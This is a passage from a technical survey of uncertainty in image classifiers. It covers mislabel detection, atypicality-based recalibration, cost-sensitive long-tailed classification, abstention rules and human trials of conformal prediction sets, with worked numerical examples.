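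One possible reason for the reversal is that CIFAR-100 has fewer images per class. The frequency variant has 2,500 different correctly labelled images per class on CIFAR-10 but 250 on CIFAR-100. With so few, the network may need altered versions of the typical images too, and the targeted scheme stops providing them after three epochs. Another possible reason is that the researchers first cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) at epoch 10 on CIFAR-10 but at epoch 40 on CIFAR-100. Networks tend to memorise more once the learning rate is low, so standard augmentation may have had more time to go wrong on CIFAR-10. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

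Targeted augmentation could therefore help find bad labels even where it is a poor way to train the final network. A developer could run it once, have someone inspect the images that stay at the bottom, and then retrain on the corrected collection with standard augmentation.

Real labelling errors are likely to be harder to find than the planted ones. A random label often makes no sense, such as "truck" for a horse, whereas human annotators tend to confuse similar classes. A horse labelled "donkey" can be hard for the network to distinguish from an unusual donkey. The method also ranks images by the probability the network gives their assigned label, so it only works on examples that already have one. D'souza and colleagues are motivated by the need to communicate uncertainty to human decision-makers, but a doctor with a new scan has no label to rank it by, and the experiment involved no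 human decisions.

### Comparing whole learning curves

*Metadata Archaeology* (Siddiqui, Rajkumar and colleagues, 2022) developed the idea into a general tool for inspecting training data. The method starts with probes, which are small sets of examples whose type is known. It uses 250 training images for each of five types: typical, atypical, randomly labelled, corrupted with visual noise, and pure noise with a random label.

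The network trains on the probes together with the rest of the data, and the researchers record its error on each image after every epoch, which gives each image a learning curve. For an image of unknown type, they find the 20 probe images with the most similar curves and count how many are of each type. If 14 of the 20 are randomly labelled, the image has an estimated 70% chance of being mislabelled. The full curve holds more information than a single ranking, because an image that was hard at first and easy later has a different curve from one that stayed hard.

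On ImageNet, the network learned typical images fastest and randomly labelled ones slowest. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the method corrected labels about as well as much more complicated methods built only for that purpose. It also assigned most test probes to the right type, although these had the same artificial defects as the training probes.

Results on real images show why a person still has to check the method's matches. Among the ImageNet photographs that the method matched to the random-label probes, some "digital watch" images did have the wrong label. In others, the object was barely visible, or the photograph contained several objects and more than one label would have been reasonable. Relabelling would fix the images with wrong labels, but not those with several reasonable ones. The atypical probes also came from the images with the lowest consistency scores, so they may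 have included mislabelled images, as in the earlier experiment.

### Making new versions of the difficult images

Flips and crops add little variety, and a newer method generates new images instead. In *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) train a network for a few epochs, split the images into two clusters based on its outputs, and select the cluster with the higher average error, usually 30–40% of the data. They add noise to each selected image, then remove it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The result resembles the original but differs in incidental details.

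Adding these images to the training data raised accuracy by up to 2.8% on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two versions of ImageNet, and worked better than generating new versions of the whole collection. Simply repeating the difficult images more than once could reduce accuracy, because the network also learned their incidental details. The method can be combined with ordinary flips and crops of every image, so the easier images can still be varied, unlike in the 2021 scheme.

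Nguyen and colleagues also use the word "noise", but they mean irrelevant detail within an image, not wrong labels. Their selection step picks images that the network is slow to learn, which would include mislabelled ones. If a horse is labelled "donkey", a generated copy of it will have the same wrong label, so the method could multiply the errors in a poorly labelled collection. A developer would probably want to check the labels first.

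### Measuring atypicality when the advice is given

A user needs information about a new case, which has no label and no learning curve. Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, propose showing how atypical the case is alongside the model's confidence. They define the atypicality of an input x as

a(x) = −max_y log P(x | y)

Here P(x | y) is how probable the input x would be if it belonged to class y. An input is atypical if it would be improbable in every class. The researchers estimate atypicality for images by fitting a bell-shaped distribution to the network's internal features for each class. Combining atypicality with confidence gives four types of prediction.

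| | Typical input | Atypical input |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | Usually reliable, such as an ordinary golden retriever | May be overconfident, such as a toy hog |
| Low confidence | Often ambiguous, such as a comic-book drawing of a hog | Untrustworthy, such as an origami hog |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that, among predictions with similar confidence, those for atypical inputs were less accurate and more overconfident. This held for image networks and for a language model that classified text. They also proved, for a simple two-class model, that overconfidence increases with atypicality. Measuring atypicality helps solve the earlier problem of a model that gives the same confidence to cases with different chances of being right, because a user can see how atypical an input is without knowing the true answer.

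Their recalibration method uses atypicality to adjust the probabilities:

p_new(k) ∝ p(k)^φ × exp(S_k), where φ = c₀ + c₁a(x) + c₂a(x)²

The exponent φ acts like an inverse temperature and is generally lower for atypical inputs. S_k is a correction for class k. It tends to be larger for rare classes, so it also partly adjusts for class frequency, as the methods described earlier do. Developers choose the S_k and the three constants using a calibration set.

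If the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, as before, and only the second class has a correction, S = 0.6, then the first class still leads the second by 0.55 to 0.37 for a typical input with φ = 1. For an atypical input with φ = 0.5, the second class leads the first by 0.45 to 0.40. The less typical the input, the more the class corrections count compared with the network's own prediction.

The researchers tested the method on Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of clinical photographs of skin conditions annotated by skin tone. The network sorted the photographs into nine classes by condition type and malignancy. With atypicality-aware recalibration, accuracy was 69% in the worst skin-tone group, while ordinary temperature scaling and a separate temperature for each skin tone reached 63% in their best group. The expected calibration error was 7.2% in the worst group, close to the other methods'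 6.2% in their best group.

The new method did this without knowing anyone's skin tone. Separate temperatures may have done poorly because some groups were small. The calibration set had 1,950 photographs of the two lightest tones but only 555 of the two darkest. Neither kind of temperature scaling can change accuracy, so the gain in accuracy depended on the class corrections. Comparing the method with those corrections alone would show how much atypicality added.

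Yuksekgonul and colleagues do not claim to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. They note that an atypical input with low confidence can have both, and that ambiguity can come from noise or from missing information. Still, theirs is the only method in this section that could give users a reason for doubt while they are deciding.

### Does telling people the source help?

In principle, the source of the uncertainty can change what a user should do. Suppose, as before, that a wrong answer loses 100 and a check loses 20. If the model's advice has a 60% chance of being right, accepting it loses 40 on average. When the model is unsure because it has seen few such cases, but the user knows them well, she might be wrong only 5% of the time after checking. Checking then loses 20 + 5 = 25 on average, so she should check. When the photograph is too blurred for anyone to read, she might still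 be wrong 40% of the time after checking. Checking then loses 20 + 40 = 60, so she should accept the advice or get a better photograph.

Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, tested whether people respond differently to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. In their first experiment, 80 people in the United States estimated the prices of 12 houses, saw a price range from a simulated AI, and could then revise their estimates. Half of them learned that the range reflected "data uncertainty" (aleatoric), and half that it reflected "knowledge uncertainty" (epistemic). Everyone first had to pass a test on the concept.

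The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved towards the middle of the AI's range:

weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who raises their estimate from $200,000 to $250,000 when the AI's estimate is $300,000 has a weight of 0.5. Wider ranges reduced reliance, but the stated source of the uncertainty made no significant difference. Reliance seemed to fall faster with knowledge uncertainty, but that trend was not significant either (p = 0.08). Holstein and colleagues still present it as a finding in their conclusion.

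Participants had no good reason to react to the source of the uncertainty. The researchers shifted the middle of each range away from the true price by three-quarters of the stated uncertainty, whether it was labelled as knowledge or data uncertainty. Advice with 40% knowledge uncertainty was therefore as inaccurate as advice with 40% data uncertainty. The experiment also gave participants no special knowledge that the AI lacked.

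In the second experiment, another 80 people priced 16 apartments. Half saw only a range, and half also saw separate ratings of the two kinds of uncertainty, from "very low" to "very high". Average reliance was almost the same, at 0.48 with the range alone and 0.45 with the ratings. People who saw the ratings responded similarly to both kinds of uncertainty. When both ratings were "very high", at least half of them ignored the advice completely.

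In an exploratory analysis, people rejected advice more often when they saw that either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty was high. The difference was significant for aleatoric uncertainty (p = 0.026) and just missed significance for epistemic uncertainty (p = 0.053). Holstein and colleagues suggest that separating the sources encouraged more critical evaluation. But only one group saw words such as "very high", and verbal statements of uncertainty can have a stronger effect than numeric ranges, as the research on public trust found. A single rating of total uncertainty, given in words, might therefore have had the same effect. The study also didn't measure whether people's estimates became more accurate, so the extra rejections may have been good or bad decisions.

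In *More Than Confidence Scores*, Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026) had 240 participants predict health insurance costs with an AI's help. Showing uncertainty from either randomness in the data or limits in the model's knowledge reduced reliance on the AI compared with showing none, and randomness in the data reduced it more. *Layers of Uncertainty* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2025), which appears to describe the same experiment, adds that low stated uncertainty increased trust compared with the AI's prediction alone, so the effect depends on the level of uncertainty as well as its source.

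This difference is the opposite of the weak trend in the first house-price experiment. It is also the opposite of what the cost example implies people should do if "randomness" means pure chance, because chance would then affect the user's own guess at least as much as the model's. People may have interpreted the word differently. Holstein and colleagues count missing details about a particular house as aleatoric. A buyer who has visited the house may know those details, and would then be right to trust the model less.

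### Problems with dividing uncertainty in two

That ambiguity affects the theory as well as the wording, because the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model, as *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) also points out. Even uncertainty about a coin toss would become epistemic for someone who knew the coin's full physical state and could predict the result better than chance, according to *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025). *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) objects that researchers use the two terms for more concepts than two terms can cover.

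Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are also difficult to estimate separately. *Position* (2025) reviews evidence that aleatoric estimates detect unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic estimates do, although detecting them is supposed to be an epistemic task. Epistemic estimates also predict disagreement among human annotators about as well as aleatoric ones. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) tested two common methods and found that neither separated the two kinds of uncertainty. A display that shows 30% uncertainty from chance and 10% from ignorance could therefore be wrong about the division even if the total is right.

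Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, disputes the definition D'souza and colleagues use, that epistemic uncertainty is the part more data reduces. Suppose all of a model's training cases come from one clinic, where the outcome is a fair coin flip. At a second clinic, every patient has the same outcome, but nobody knows which. This uncertainty is entirely a lack of knowledge, and a single case from the second clinic would remove it, but even a million more cases from the first would not reduce it.

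Young therefore divides uncertainty into three kinds: chance, ignorance that more of the same data would reduce, and ignorance that only data from another source would reduce. The distinction between the second and third kinds is less sharp when relevant cases are rare rather than absent. In one version of the example, one training case in 10,000 comes from the second clinic, whose outcomes may be somewhat noisy. After 5,000 cases, at least a quarter of the original epistemic uncertainty remains on average.

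By the same reasoning, the uncertainty from a wrong label is irreducible only if the developer keeps collecting data in the same way. More photographs will not correct the label, but a second annotator can. The question "can more data fix this?" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies which data. This doesn't undermine D'souza and colleagues' practical advice, because they recommend relabelling anyway.

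Young's other result concerns ensembles of networks, whose disagreement is often used to estimate epistemic uncertainty. The networks may all give a 50% probability for the second clinic, and their agreement then suggests that the remaining uncertainty is pure chance. In other training conditions, their disagreement depends on the random starting weights and a setting the developer chose. Holstein and colleagues suggest that a diagnostic system might show doctors only its epistemic uncertainty when it encounters a rare condition, to prompt them to consult another expert. If the system estimates that uncertainty from an ensemble, the warning might not appear, because the same cases are missing from every network's training data.

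## Unequal costs and abstention when classes are rare

A correct probability isn't enough to decide what to do, because missing a rare case can do far more harm than a false alarm. Suppose a model gives a patient a 15% chance of having a rare disease, and that missing the disease does 10 units of harm while a false alarm does 1. If the doctor treats the patient as healthy, the average harm is 0.15 × 10 = 1.5. If she treats the patient as ill, it is 0.85 × 1 = 0.85. She should therefore act as if the patient is ill, even though that is probably wrong. The two averages are equal when the chance of disease is 1/11, so treating the patient as ill is better whenever the chance is above about 9%.

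Developers can leave this calculation to the user or build it into the model, as Li and Zhang (2025) do in *Making Reliable and Flexible Decisions in Long-tailed Classification*. Their method, RF-DLC, uses the costs both in training and when the model chooses its answer.

### The utility matrix

A utility matrix U represents the costs, with a row for each true class and a column for each possible answer. The entry U(y, d) is the value of answering d when the truth is y. If all errors are equally bad, correct answers get 1 and errors get 0.

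To protect rare classes, Li and Zhang order the classes from most to least common and give a negative value to any error that moves a case into a more common class. In their five-class example, mistaking the rarest class for the second rarest has a value of −0.5, and mistaking it for the most common has a value of −1. Errors that move a case into a rarer class have a value of 0. These values use rarity as a stand-in for harm, so a rare but harmless skin mark gets the same protection as a rare cancer. Developers can instead penalise specific errors, such as mistaking a bird for a plane in an airport system.

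### Training with the costs

Li and Zhang want to maximise the *integrated gain*. This is the value of the model's answers, averaged over the cases it will meet in use and over all the networks that are plausible given the training data. Nobody can compute that average exactly. They use a variational method, which replaces the full range of plausible networks with a simpler distribution q (three networks in most of their experiments) and maximises a lower bound on the logarithm of the gain. In outline, the objective is

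L = Σᵢ (1/n(yᵢ)) × [log p(yᵢ | xᵢ) + Σₖ U(k, yᵢ) × log p(k | xᵢ)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

averaged over the networks in q. Here xᵢ is a training image, yᵢ is its class and n(yᵢ) is the number of training images in that class.

- Dividing by n(yᵢ) makes every class count equally, which is the right correction for label shift if the classes are equally common in use.
- The first logarithm is the ordinary training objective, and the second term adds the costs.
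- The KL term measures how far q is from a prior distribution over networks. In practice, it discourages large weights and keeps the three networks different from each other.

For a new case x, the model sums Σₖ U(k, d) × log p(k | x) over its networks for each answer d and picks the answer with the highest total.

The calculation for the patient multiplied costs by probabilities, but Li and Zhang multiply values by log-probabilities, which they consider more stable in training. The logarithm of a probability is negative, so multiplying it by a negative value gives a positive score, and a heavier penalty raises the score of the answer it should discourage. With values of −10 for a missed disease, −1 for a false alarm and 0 for correct answers, "healthy" scores −10 × ln 0.15 = 19.0 and "ill" scores −1 × ln 0.85 = 0.2, so the formula picks "healthy".

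Swapping the matrix's rows and columns would make the penalties work in the intended direction. The reported results change in that direction, so the code may differ from the printed formula. But even with the swap, the formula gives "healthy" for this patient, by 1.9 to 1.6.

The costs a developer enters also aren't quite the ones the model uses. To limit the loss of accuracy, Li and Zhang divide the cost term by a factor they tune for each data set. The factor is 0.002 for CIFAR-10-LT and 50 for ImageNet-LT, so the same cost matrix gets 25,000 times as much weight in the first as in the second. A hospital that chose a cost ratio of ten to one couldn't assume the model was using it.

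### The False Head Rate

The *False Head Rate* is the share of tail-class images that the model assigns to a head class:

FHR = (tail images predicted as head) / (all tail images)

The table gives the rates when the rarer half of the classes counts as the tail. RIDE, an ensemble method from 2020, was the best of the earlier methods on all three data sets.

| False Head Rate | Ordinary training | RIDE | RF-DLC |
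|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | 37.9% | 17.8% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 73.0% | 39.5% | 31.3% |
| ImageNet-LT | 12.8% | 11.4% | 9.7% |

Most of the lead over RIDE on CIFAR-100-LT comes from the costs. When Li and Zhang replaced the tail-sensitive matrix with the plain one, the rate was 38.6%, close to RIDE's. Overall accuracy was 49.9% with either matrix. On CIFAR-10-LT, penalties on specific errors cut the share of birds labelled as planes from 5.1% to 3.8%, and accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points.

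*Long-tailed Classification from a Bayesian-decision-theory Perspective* (Li and Zhang, 2023) introduced the approach and the False Head Rate, and the False Head Rates in the table date from the same year. The 2025 paper adds the test with birds and planes and another on small images of skin conditions. On the skin images, RF-DLC lowered the False Head Rate from 52.7% to 35.6% and raised accuracy from 69.5% to 77.7%, but it still misclassified 56% of the images from the rarest classes.

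A model could get a False Head Rate of zero by assigning every case to a tail class, so the rate should be reported with a count of false alarms. Overall accuracy on a balanced test set partly accounts for false alarms, but it doesn't show how many there would be where the disease is rare. Suppose a cost matrix cuts the share of ill patients whom the model misses from 40% to 30% and raises the share of healthy patients it calls ill from 5% to 8%. Among 500 ill and 500 healthy patients, this change prevents 50 misses and adds 15 false alarms. Among 10 ill and 990 healthy patients, it prevents one miss and adds about 30 false alarms, which is a net loss even if a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm.

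### An earlier score based on evidence

Any calculation with costs needs good probabilities, and those for tail classes are often poor. Li, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Long-Tailed Classification*, had tried to measure directly how much evidence a network has for its answer. They replace the softmax with a function that gives each of the K classes a non-negative amount of evidence eₖ. From these amounts they compute

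αₖ = eₖ + 1, S = Σₖ αₖ, bₖ = eₖ / S, u = K / S

Here bₖ is the belief in class k and u is the uncertainty. The beliefs and u add up to 1. The αₖ define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely different sets of class probabilities are, and αₖ/S is the average probability of class k. Evidence of 5, 2 and 2 for three classes gives average probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, with an uncertainty of 3/12 = 25%. Evidence of 59, 29 and 29 gives the same probabilities but an uncertainty of 2.5%. So u can distinguish two cases that would look identical in a softmax output. An extra penalty in training pushes the evidence for wrong classes towards zero, because that evidence could otherwise raise the total and lower u without justification.

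The method uses several networks and trains the later ones only on images that left the earlier ones uncertain, so images from tail classes tend to get more of them. It combines the uncertainties of two networks by Dempster's rule:

u = u₁u₂ / (1 − C)

where C adds up the products of the two networks' beliefs in different classes. Suppose each network has an uncertainty of 0.2 and puts a belief of 0.8 in one class. If they favour the same class, C is 0 and the combined uncertainty is 0.04. If they favour different classes, C is 0.64 and the combined uncertainty is 0.11. That is higher than when they agree, but still lower than either network's own 0.2, although the two contradict each other. A user who saw only u would miss the conflict.

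In a later comparison by Li and Zhang, the evidential score barely improved calibration on rare classes. (Bolian Li is the first author of both papers.) The expected calibration error on these classes was 36.8% with ordinary softmax confidence, 34.5% with the evidential score and 16.7% with RF-DLC. RF-DLC's improvement is large, but an error of that size could still easily put the patient's 15% on the wrong side of the 9% threshold. The evidential score had the best AUC on rare classes, at 68% against 62% for softmax confidence and 63% for RF-DLC, but AUC measures how well a score ranks cases, not whether its values match accuracy.

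### One cut-off for every class

A model can also decline to answer and pass the case to a person. Chow's rule does this whenever the model's confidence falls below a single cut-off, which is the best rule if every error costs the same. Suppose instead that missing the disease costs 10, a false alarm costs 1, and a person can settle the case correctly at a cost of 0.5. If the chance of disease is p, answering "healthy" costs 10p on average and answering "ill" costs 1 − p. The average cost is lowest if the model answers "healthy" when p is below 5%, answers "ill" when p is above 50%, and passes the case to the person in between. The model should therefore need 95% confidence to answer "healthy" but only 50% to answer "ill".

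Even with equal costs, a single cut-off can work badly for rare classes. A model that is unsure about rare cases passes most of them to people. Others get through with a wrong answer, because the model can confidently assign a rare case to a common class that it resembles. In the earlier 99-to-1 example, 10 of the 109 cases that the model labelled "head" with 91% confidence belonged to the tail. A cut-off of 0.8 lets all 10 errors through, even though the model is perfectly calibrated. Both problems appear in this hypothetical set of 1,000 cases.

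| | Cases | Right without abstention | Passed to a person | Answered by the model | Right among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 950 | 870 (92%) | 95 (10%) | 855 | 830 (97%) |
| Rare | 50 | 25 (50%) | 30 (60%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |

Abstention raises overall accuracy from 89.5% to 95.8% on the cases the model answers. But the model abstains on rare cases six times as often as on common ones, and its accuracy on the rare cases it does answer falls from 50% to 40%. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) therefore measures, for each group, the share of cases the model answers and its accuracy on them.

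In *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024), most methods declined to classify a disproportionate share of cases from the rarer class on seven two-class data sets. The exceptions were AUCROSS and PLUGINAUC.

A model can reasonably decline more rare cases, since it is more often wrong about them. Declining helps only if the person who receives the case is more likely than the model to get it right. Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* that systems that choose among several experts tend to favour the one who suits most cases and overlook specialists, though the experts in their experiments are models.

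### Rules for each group or class

Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Reject Meets Long-Tail Learning*, worked out the best rule for a different goal, the balanced error. This is the model's error rate on the cases it answers, computed separately for head and tail classes and then averaged. The best rule answers with the class that has the largest p(y)/α(y), and declines if

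max p(y)/α(y) < Σₖ [1/α(k) − μ(k)] × p(k) − c

Here c is the cost of declining, and α and μ are the same for all classes in a group. α is the number of groups multiplied by the share of all cases that belong to the group and get an answer. The model in the table answers 855 common and 20 rare cases, so a rare class's probability would count about 43 times as much as a common one's. The μ values adjust how readily the rule answers cases from each group. Unlike Chow's rule, this rule has no fixed cut-off, because the right-hand side depends on the probabilities of all the classes.

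The formula is circular because α depends on which cases the rule answers, and the rule depends on α. Narasimhan and colleagues start with a guess for α, apply the rule to held-out cases, count the answered cases in each group, update α and repeat. They do this for a range of μ values and keep the rule with the lowest balanced error. The network doesn't have to be retrained, and with two groups only one number has to be tuned.

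They treated classes with 20 or fewer training images as the tail and averaged the balanced error over different rates of abstention, so lower figures are better.

| Balanced error | Chow's rule | Chow's rule, network retrained for balance | New rule, no retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-LT | 0.509 | 0.359 | 0.292 |
| ImageNet-LT | 0.409 | 0.213 | 0.205 |
| iNaturalist | 0.131 | 0.111 | 0.108 |

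The new rule clearly beats Chow's rule on the same network. Its lead over retraining is small except on CIFAR-100-LT, and on ImageNet-LT it did slightly worse than another form of retraining that focuses on the group with the highest error (0.197). Pooling the rare classes gives developers more cases to tune the rule on, but the rule could still do badly on one rare disease even if it does well on the rare classes overall.

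Chow's rule remained the best on the ordinary error rate, so choosing between the rules depends on how much an error on a rare case matters. The balanced error sets this weight automatically. For the model in the table, an error on an answered rare case counts 43 times as much as one on an answered common case, only because the model answers 43 times as many common cases. A hospital might prefer a ratio of 10 or 200.

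With two classes, the best rule for the balanced error simplifies to a separate fixed cut-off for each class. An older rule from *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) uses separate cut-offs for any number of classes. It divides each class's probability by that class's cut-off and picks the class with the largest ratio, but declines to answer if no ratio reaches 1. With the cut-offs of 95% for "healthy" and 50% for "ill", the patient with a 15% chance of disease has ratios of 0.89 and 0.30, so the model passes the case to a person.

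A model can also give a partial answer instead of abstaining entirely. *Solving Long-tailed Recognition with Deep Realistic Taxonomic Classifier* (Wu, Morgado and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that can stop at a broader category when it can't name the exact class reliably. Knowing that a plant is probably some kind of orchid gives a botanist a better starting point than an unlabelled photograph.

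### When the user sees only a recommendation

Suppose the model applies the costs itself and displays only "ill". The doctor can't tell whether the chance of disease is 15% or 95%. She needs to know because the cost of a false alarm depends on what she does next. A false alarm might cost 1 if it leads to a blood test and 20 if it leads to an operation. If missing the disease still costs 10, the threshold for operating is 20/30, or 67%. A 15% chance of disease therefore justifies the blood test but not the operation. She may also add her own safety margin without knowing that the model already includes one.

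A cost-sensitive model can also look incompetent. Given 100 patients who each have a 15% chance of disease, it calls all 100 ill and is wrong for about 85 of them. In von Felten and colleagues' experiment, people rarely took advice from the model that over-diagnosed dengue fever, even when the advice was right. That model's errors came from unbalanced training data, but a user who sees only the diagnoses can't tell deliberate caution from bad training.

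Li and Zhang provide some evidence for building the costs into training. On CIFAR-100-LT, a method that applied the costs only after training had a False Head Rate of 42.0%, compared with 30.2% for RF-DLC, and its accuracy was 6.6 percentage points lower. But they don't report whether that method also used three networks, and the method didn't correct for the change in prevalence between training and test. Adding a correction for class size during training raised accuracy by 2 points and barely changed the False Head Rate.

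Keeping the costs out of training makes them easier to change. RF-DLC has to be given the costs before training, so a hospital that revises them has to retrain the model, whereas a doctor with a probability can just apply a new threshold. A display could give her the recommendation, the probability and the threshold, for example "test advised: 15% chance of disease, threshold 9%". The probability would have to be accurate for her patients. RF-DLC's probabilities would first need correcting for prevalence, because its training weights every class equally.

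## Prediction sets as advice to people labelling images

When a model is uncertain which class is right, it can show the user a *prediction set* instead of declining the case. This is a list of candidate answers built to contain the true one with a chosen probability. Conformal prediction is a popular way to build such lists because it works with any classifier, even one with badly calibrated confidences. In a randomised trial, people labelled photographs and texts more accurately with conformal sets than with lists of a fixed length. The benefit is less certain on difficult cases, where the sets get long, and on rare classes, because the chosen probability holds only on average over all cases.

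### Building a set from ten examples

Split conformal prediction needs a trained classifier and some labelled examples it was not trained on. Suppose a developer has ten such calibration examples and wants prediction sets that contain the true class at least 80% of the time.

1. She gives each example a score, which is 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the true class. In order, the ten scores are 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.19, 0.26, 0.34, 0.48, 0.59, 0.70 and 0.92. The last example is one that the classifier got badly wrong.
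2. She finds the cut-off, or quantile. With n examples and an accepted error rate of α, it is the score in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Here 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, so she takes the ninth score, 0.70.
3. For a new image, she scores every class in the same way and lists those that score 0.70 or less. These are the classes with a probability of at least 0.30.

If the classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the set contains only the first. If the probabilities are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, it contains the first two. If no class reaches 0.30, the set is empty, which is a drawback of this simple score. Another common method, RAPS, adds up the probabilities from the most likely class downwards and penalises large sets.

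The method assumes that the ten examples and the new image are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. This holds if all eleven are random draws from the same source. The score of the new image's true class is then equally likely to take any of the 11 places in the ranking. The set contains the true class whenever that score is among the nine lowest, which has a probability of 9/11, or about 82%. This is true even for a poor classifier, though its sets tend to be longer.

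Ten examples are too few for a target of 95%. The position would be 11 × 0.95 = 10.45, rounded up to 11, but there is no eleventh score, so the developer would have to list every class.

### What the guarantee covers

The 82% is an average over many new images and many possible calibration sets. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point out that people overlook this when they describe the guarantee as applying to one particular set. The developer has only one calibration set, and her prediction sets may contain the true label more or less often than the average. With ten calibration examples, about one calibration set in twenty gives coverage below 60%. Coverage typically differs from the average by 11 percentage points with ten examples and by about 1 point with 1,000.

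The guarantee concerns *marginal coverage*, the share of all cases in which the set contains the true answer. Suppose the sets contain the true answer for 875 of 950 common cases and 25 of 50 rare ones. The total is 900 out of 1,000, which meets a 90% target even though the sets miss half of the rare cases. Class-conditional coverage would require 90% for each class, which is difficult to achieve when a class has few calibration examples.

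The 90% is also an average over all cases, not the probability that a particular set contains the truth. Coverage might be 97% on clear photographs and 70% on blurred ones. Hullman and colleagues note that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual case without assumptions about the data, yet some applied papers describe conformal sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. The guarantee also fails if the user's cases stop resembling the calibration examples, for instance because a disease has become more common.

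### A trial with equal coverage

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested whether people benefit from the varying length of conformal sets or just from having some suggestions. In a preregistered trial, 450 people each did one of three tasks with either no advice, the model's three most likely labels, or a conformal set made with RAPS. Each combination of task and advice had 50 people.

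In the first task, people named household objects photographed from awkward angles. They saw each photograph for 0.22 seconds and chose from 20 classes. In the second, they decided which of ten sentiments a Reddit comment expressed. In the third, they sorted names in Wikipedia sentences into 20 types, such as "athlete" or "political party". After 20 practice items, each person labelled 100 photographs or 50 texts and learned the right answer after each one. They could choose any label, even one the model had not suggested. The lists did not show probabilities.

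The researchers measured how often the three-label lists contained the correct label on the calibration data, then built conformal sets with that rate as their target. The table gives effects on accuracy in units of the standard deviation between people.

| | Photographs | Comments | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model's first choice | 83.3% | 67.2% | 91.1% |
| Coverage of three-label lists | 95.0% | 94.4% | 98.3% |
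| Coverage of conformal sets | 94.1% | 91.8% | 98.2% |
| Average length of conformal sets | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |
| Effect of conformal sets compared with no advice | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Effect of conformal sets compared with three labels | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

People were more accurate with conformal sets than with three-label lists on all three tasks (p = 0.01, 0.02 and 0.0008). These tests were one-sided, but the p-values would still be about 0.04 or lower if doubled. On the comments, people were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with three labels. The conformal sets contained the correct label slightly less often, so better coverage can't explain the gain.

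Conformal sets had an inconsistent effect on speed. People sorted names clearly faster with them than with either alternative. On the other two tasks, response times did not differ significantly, though people with no advice were the fastest on the comments.

Conformal sets were shorter on average than the three-label lists, and their length showed how sure the model was. The trial can't separate the effects of these two differences. In an exploratory analysis, conformal sets helped most when they contained a single label. A three-label list always includes at least two wrong answers, even when the photograph is easy for the model to classify. In a further test on the comments, 50 new participants used longer conformal sets, averaging 2.77 labels, and scored 56.9%. The drop from 59.1% is within the margin of error, but it is consistent with single-label sets being the most helpful, since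 the longer version produced fewer of them.

A single-label set is much like the model's top prediction with a note that the model is confident. No group in the trial saw the top prediction with a confidence figure, so the results don't show that sets are better than confidence scores. On the comments and names, the model's top prediction was more accurate than people given any of the three kinds of advice.

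On the photographs, people without advice already beat the model, and conformal sets improved their accuracy further. But on objects the model was poor at recognising, such as bandages, batteries and buckets, people with conformal sets tended to do worse than people with no advice. All the classes were equally common in the test, so rarity wasn't the cause. Models are often weak on rare classes, though, and their suggestions could mislead people there in the same way.

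The display also encouraged the misreading that Hullman and colleagues describe. For each comment, it gave a 92% probability that the set contained the correct label, although 92% was the average across all comments. People chose a label from the set 92% of the time on the comments and 95% on the photographs, which is close to the stated coverage but doesn't show that the sets they rejected were the ones missing the correct label.

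### Blurred and snowy photographs

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) did include a group that saw the top prediction with its confidence, in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. (This is not the Zhang who led the income experiment.) They recruited 600 people, who each labelled 16 images from ImageNet, using a search tool to find labels among 1,000 options. One group saw no predictions. The others saw the model's top prediction, its top ten, or a conformal set with a target of 95%. The top-prediction and top-ten displays included softmax confidences, while the conformal set only listed its labels in order of confidence.

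Twelve of each person's 16 images were corrupted with heavy blur, artificial snow or frost. These images are atypical, but they don't come from rare classes. The researchers also labelled each image hard if the model gave its true label a probability below about 49%, and easy otherwise.

| Images | Average length of conformal set | Accuracy with top prediction | Accuracy with top ten | Accuracy with conformal set |
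|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, shorter sets | 8 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Corrupted, easy | 17 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Corrupted, hard, shorter sets | 30 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Corrupted, hard, longer sets | 91 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

Conformal sets did best on the hard images in the table and worst on the easy corrupted ones. On ordinary hard images, people given longer conformal sets, averaging 51 labels, were right only 52.8% of the time. Zhang and colleagues think long lists are tiring to search.

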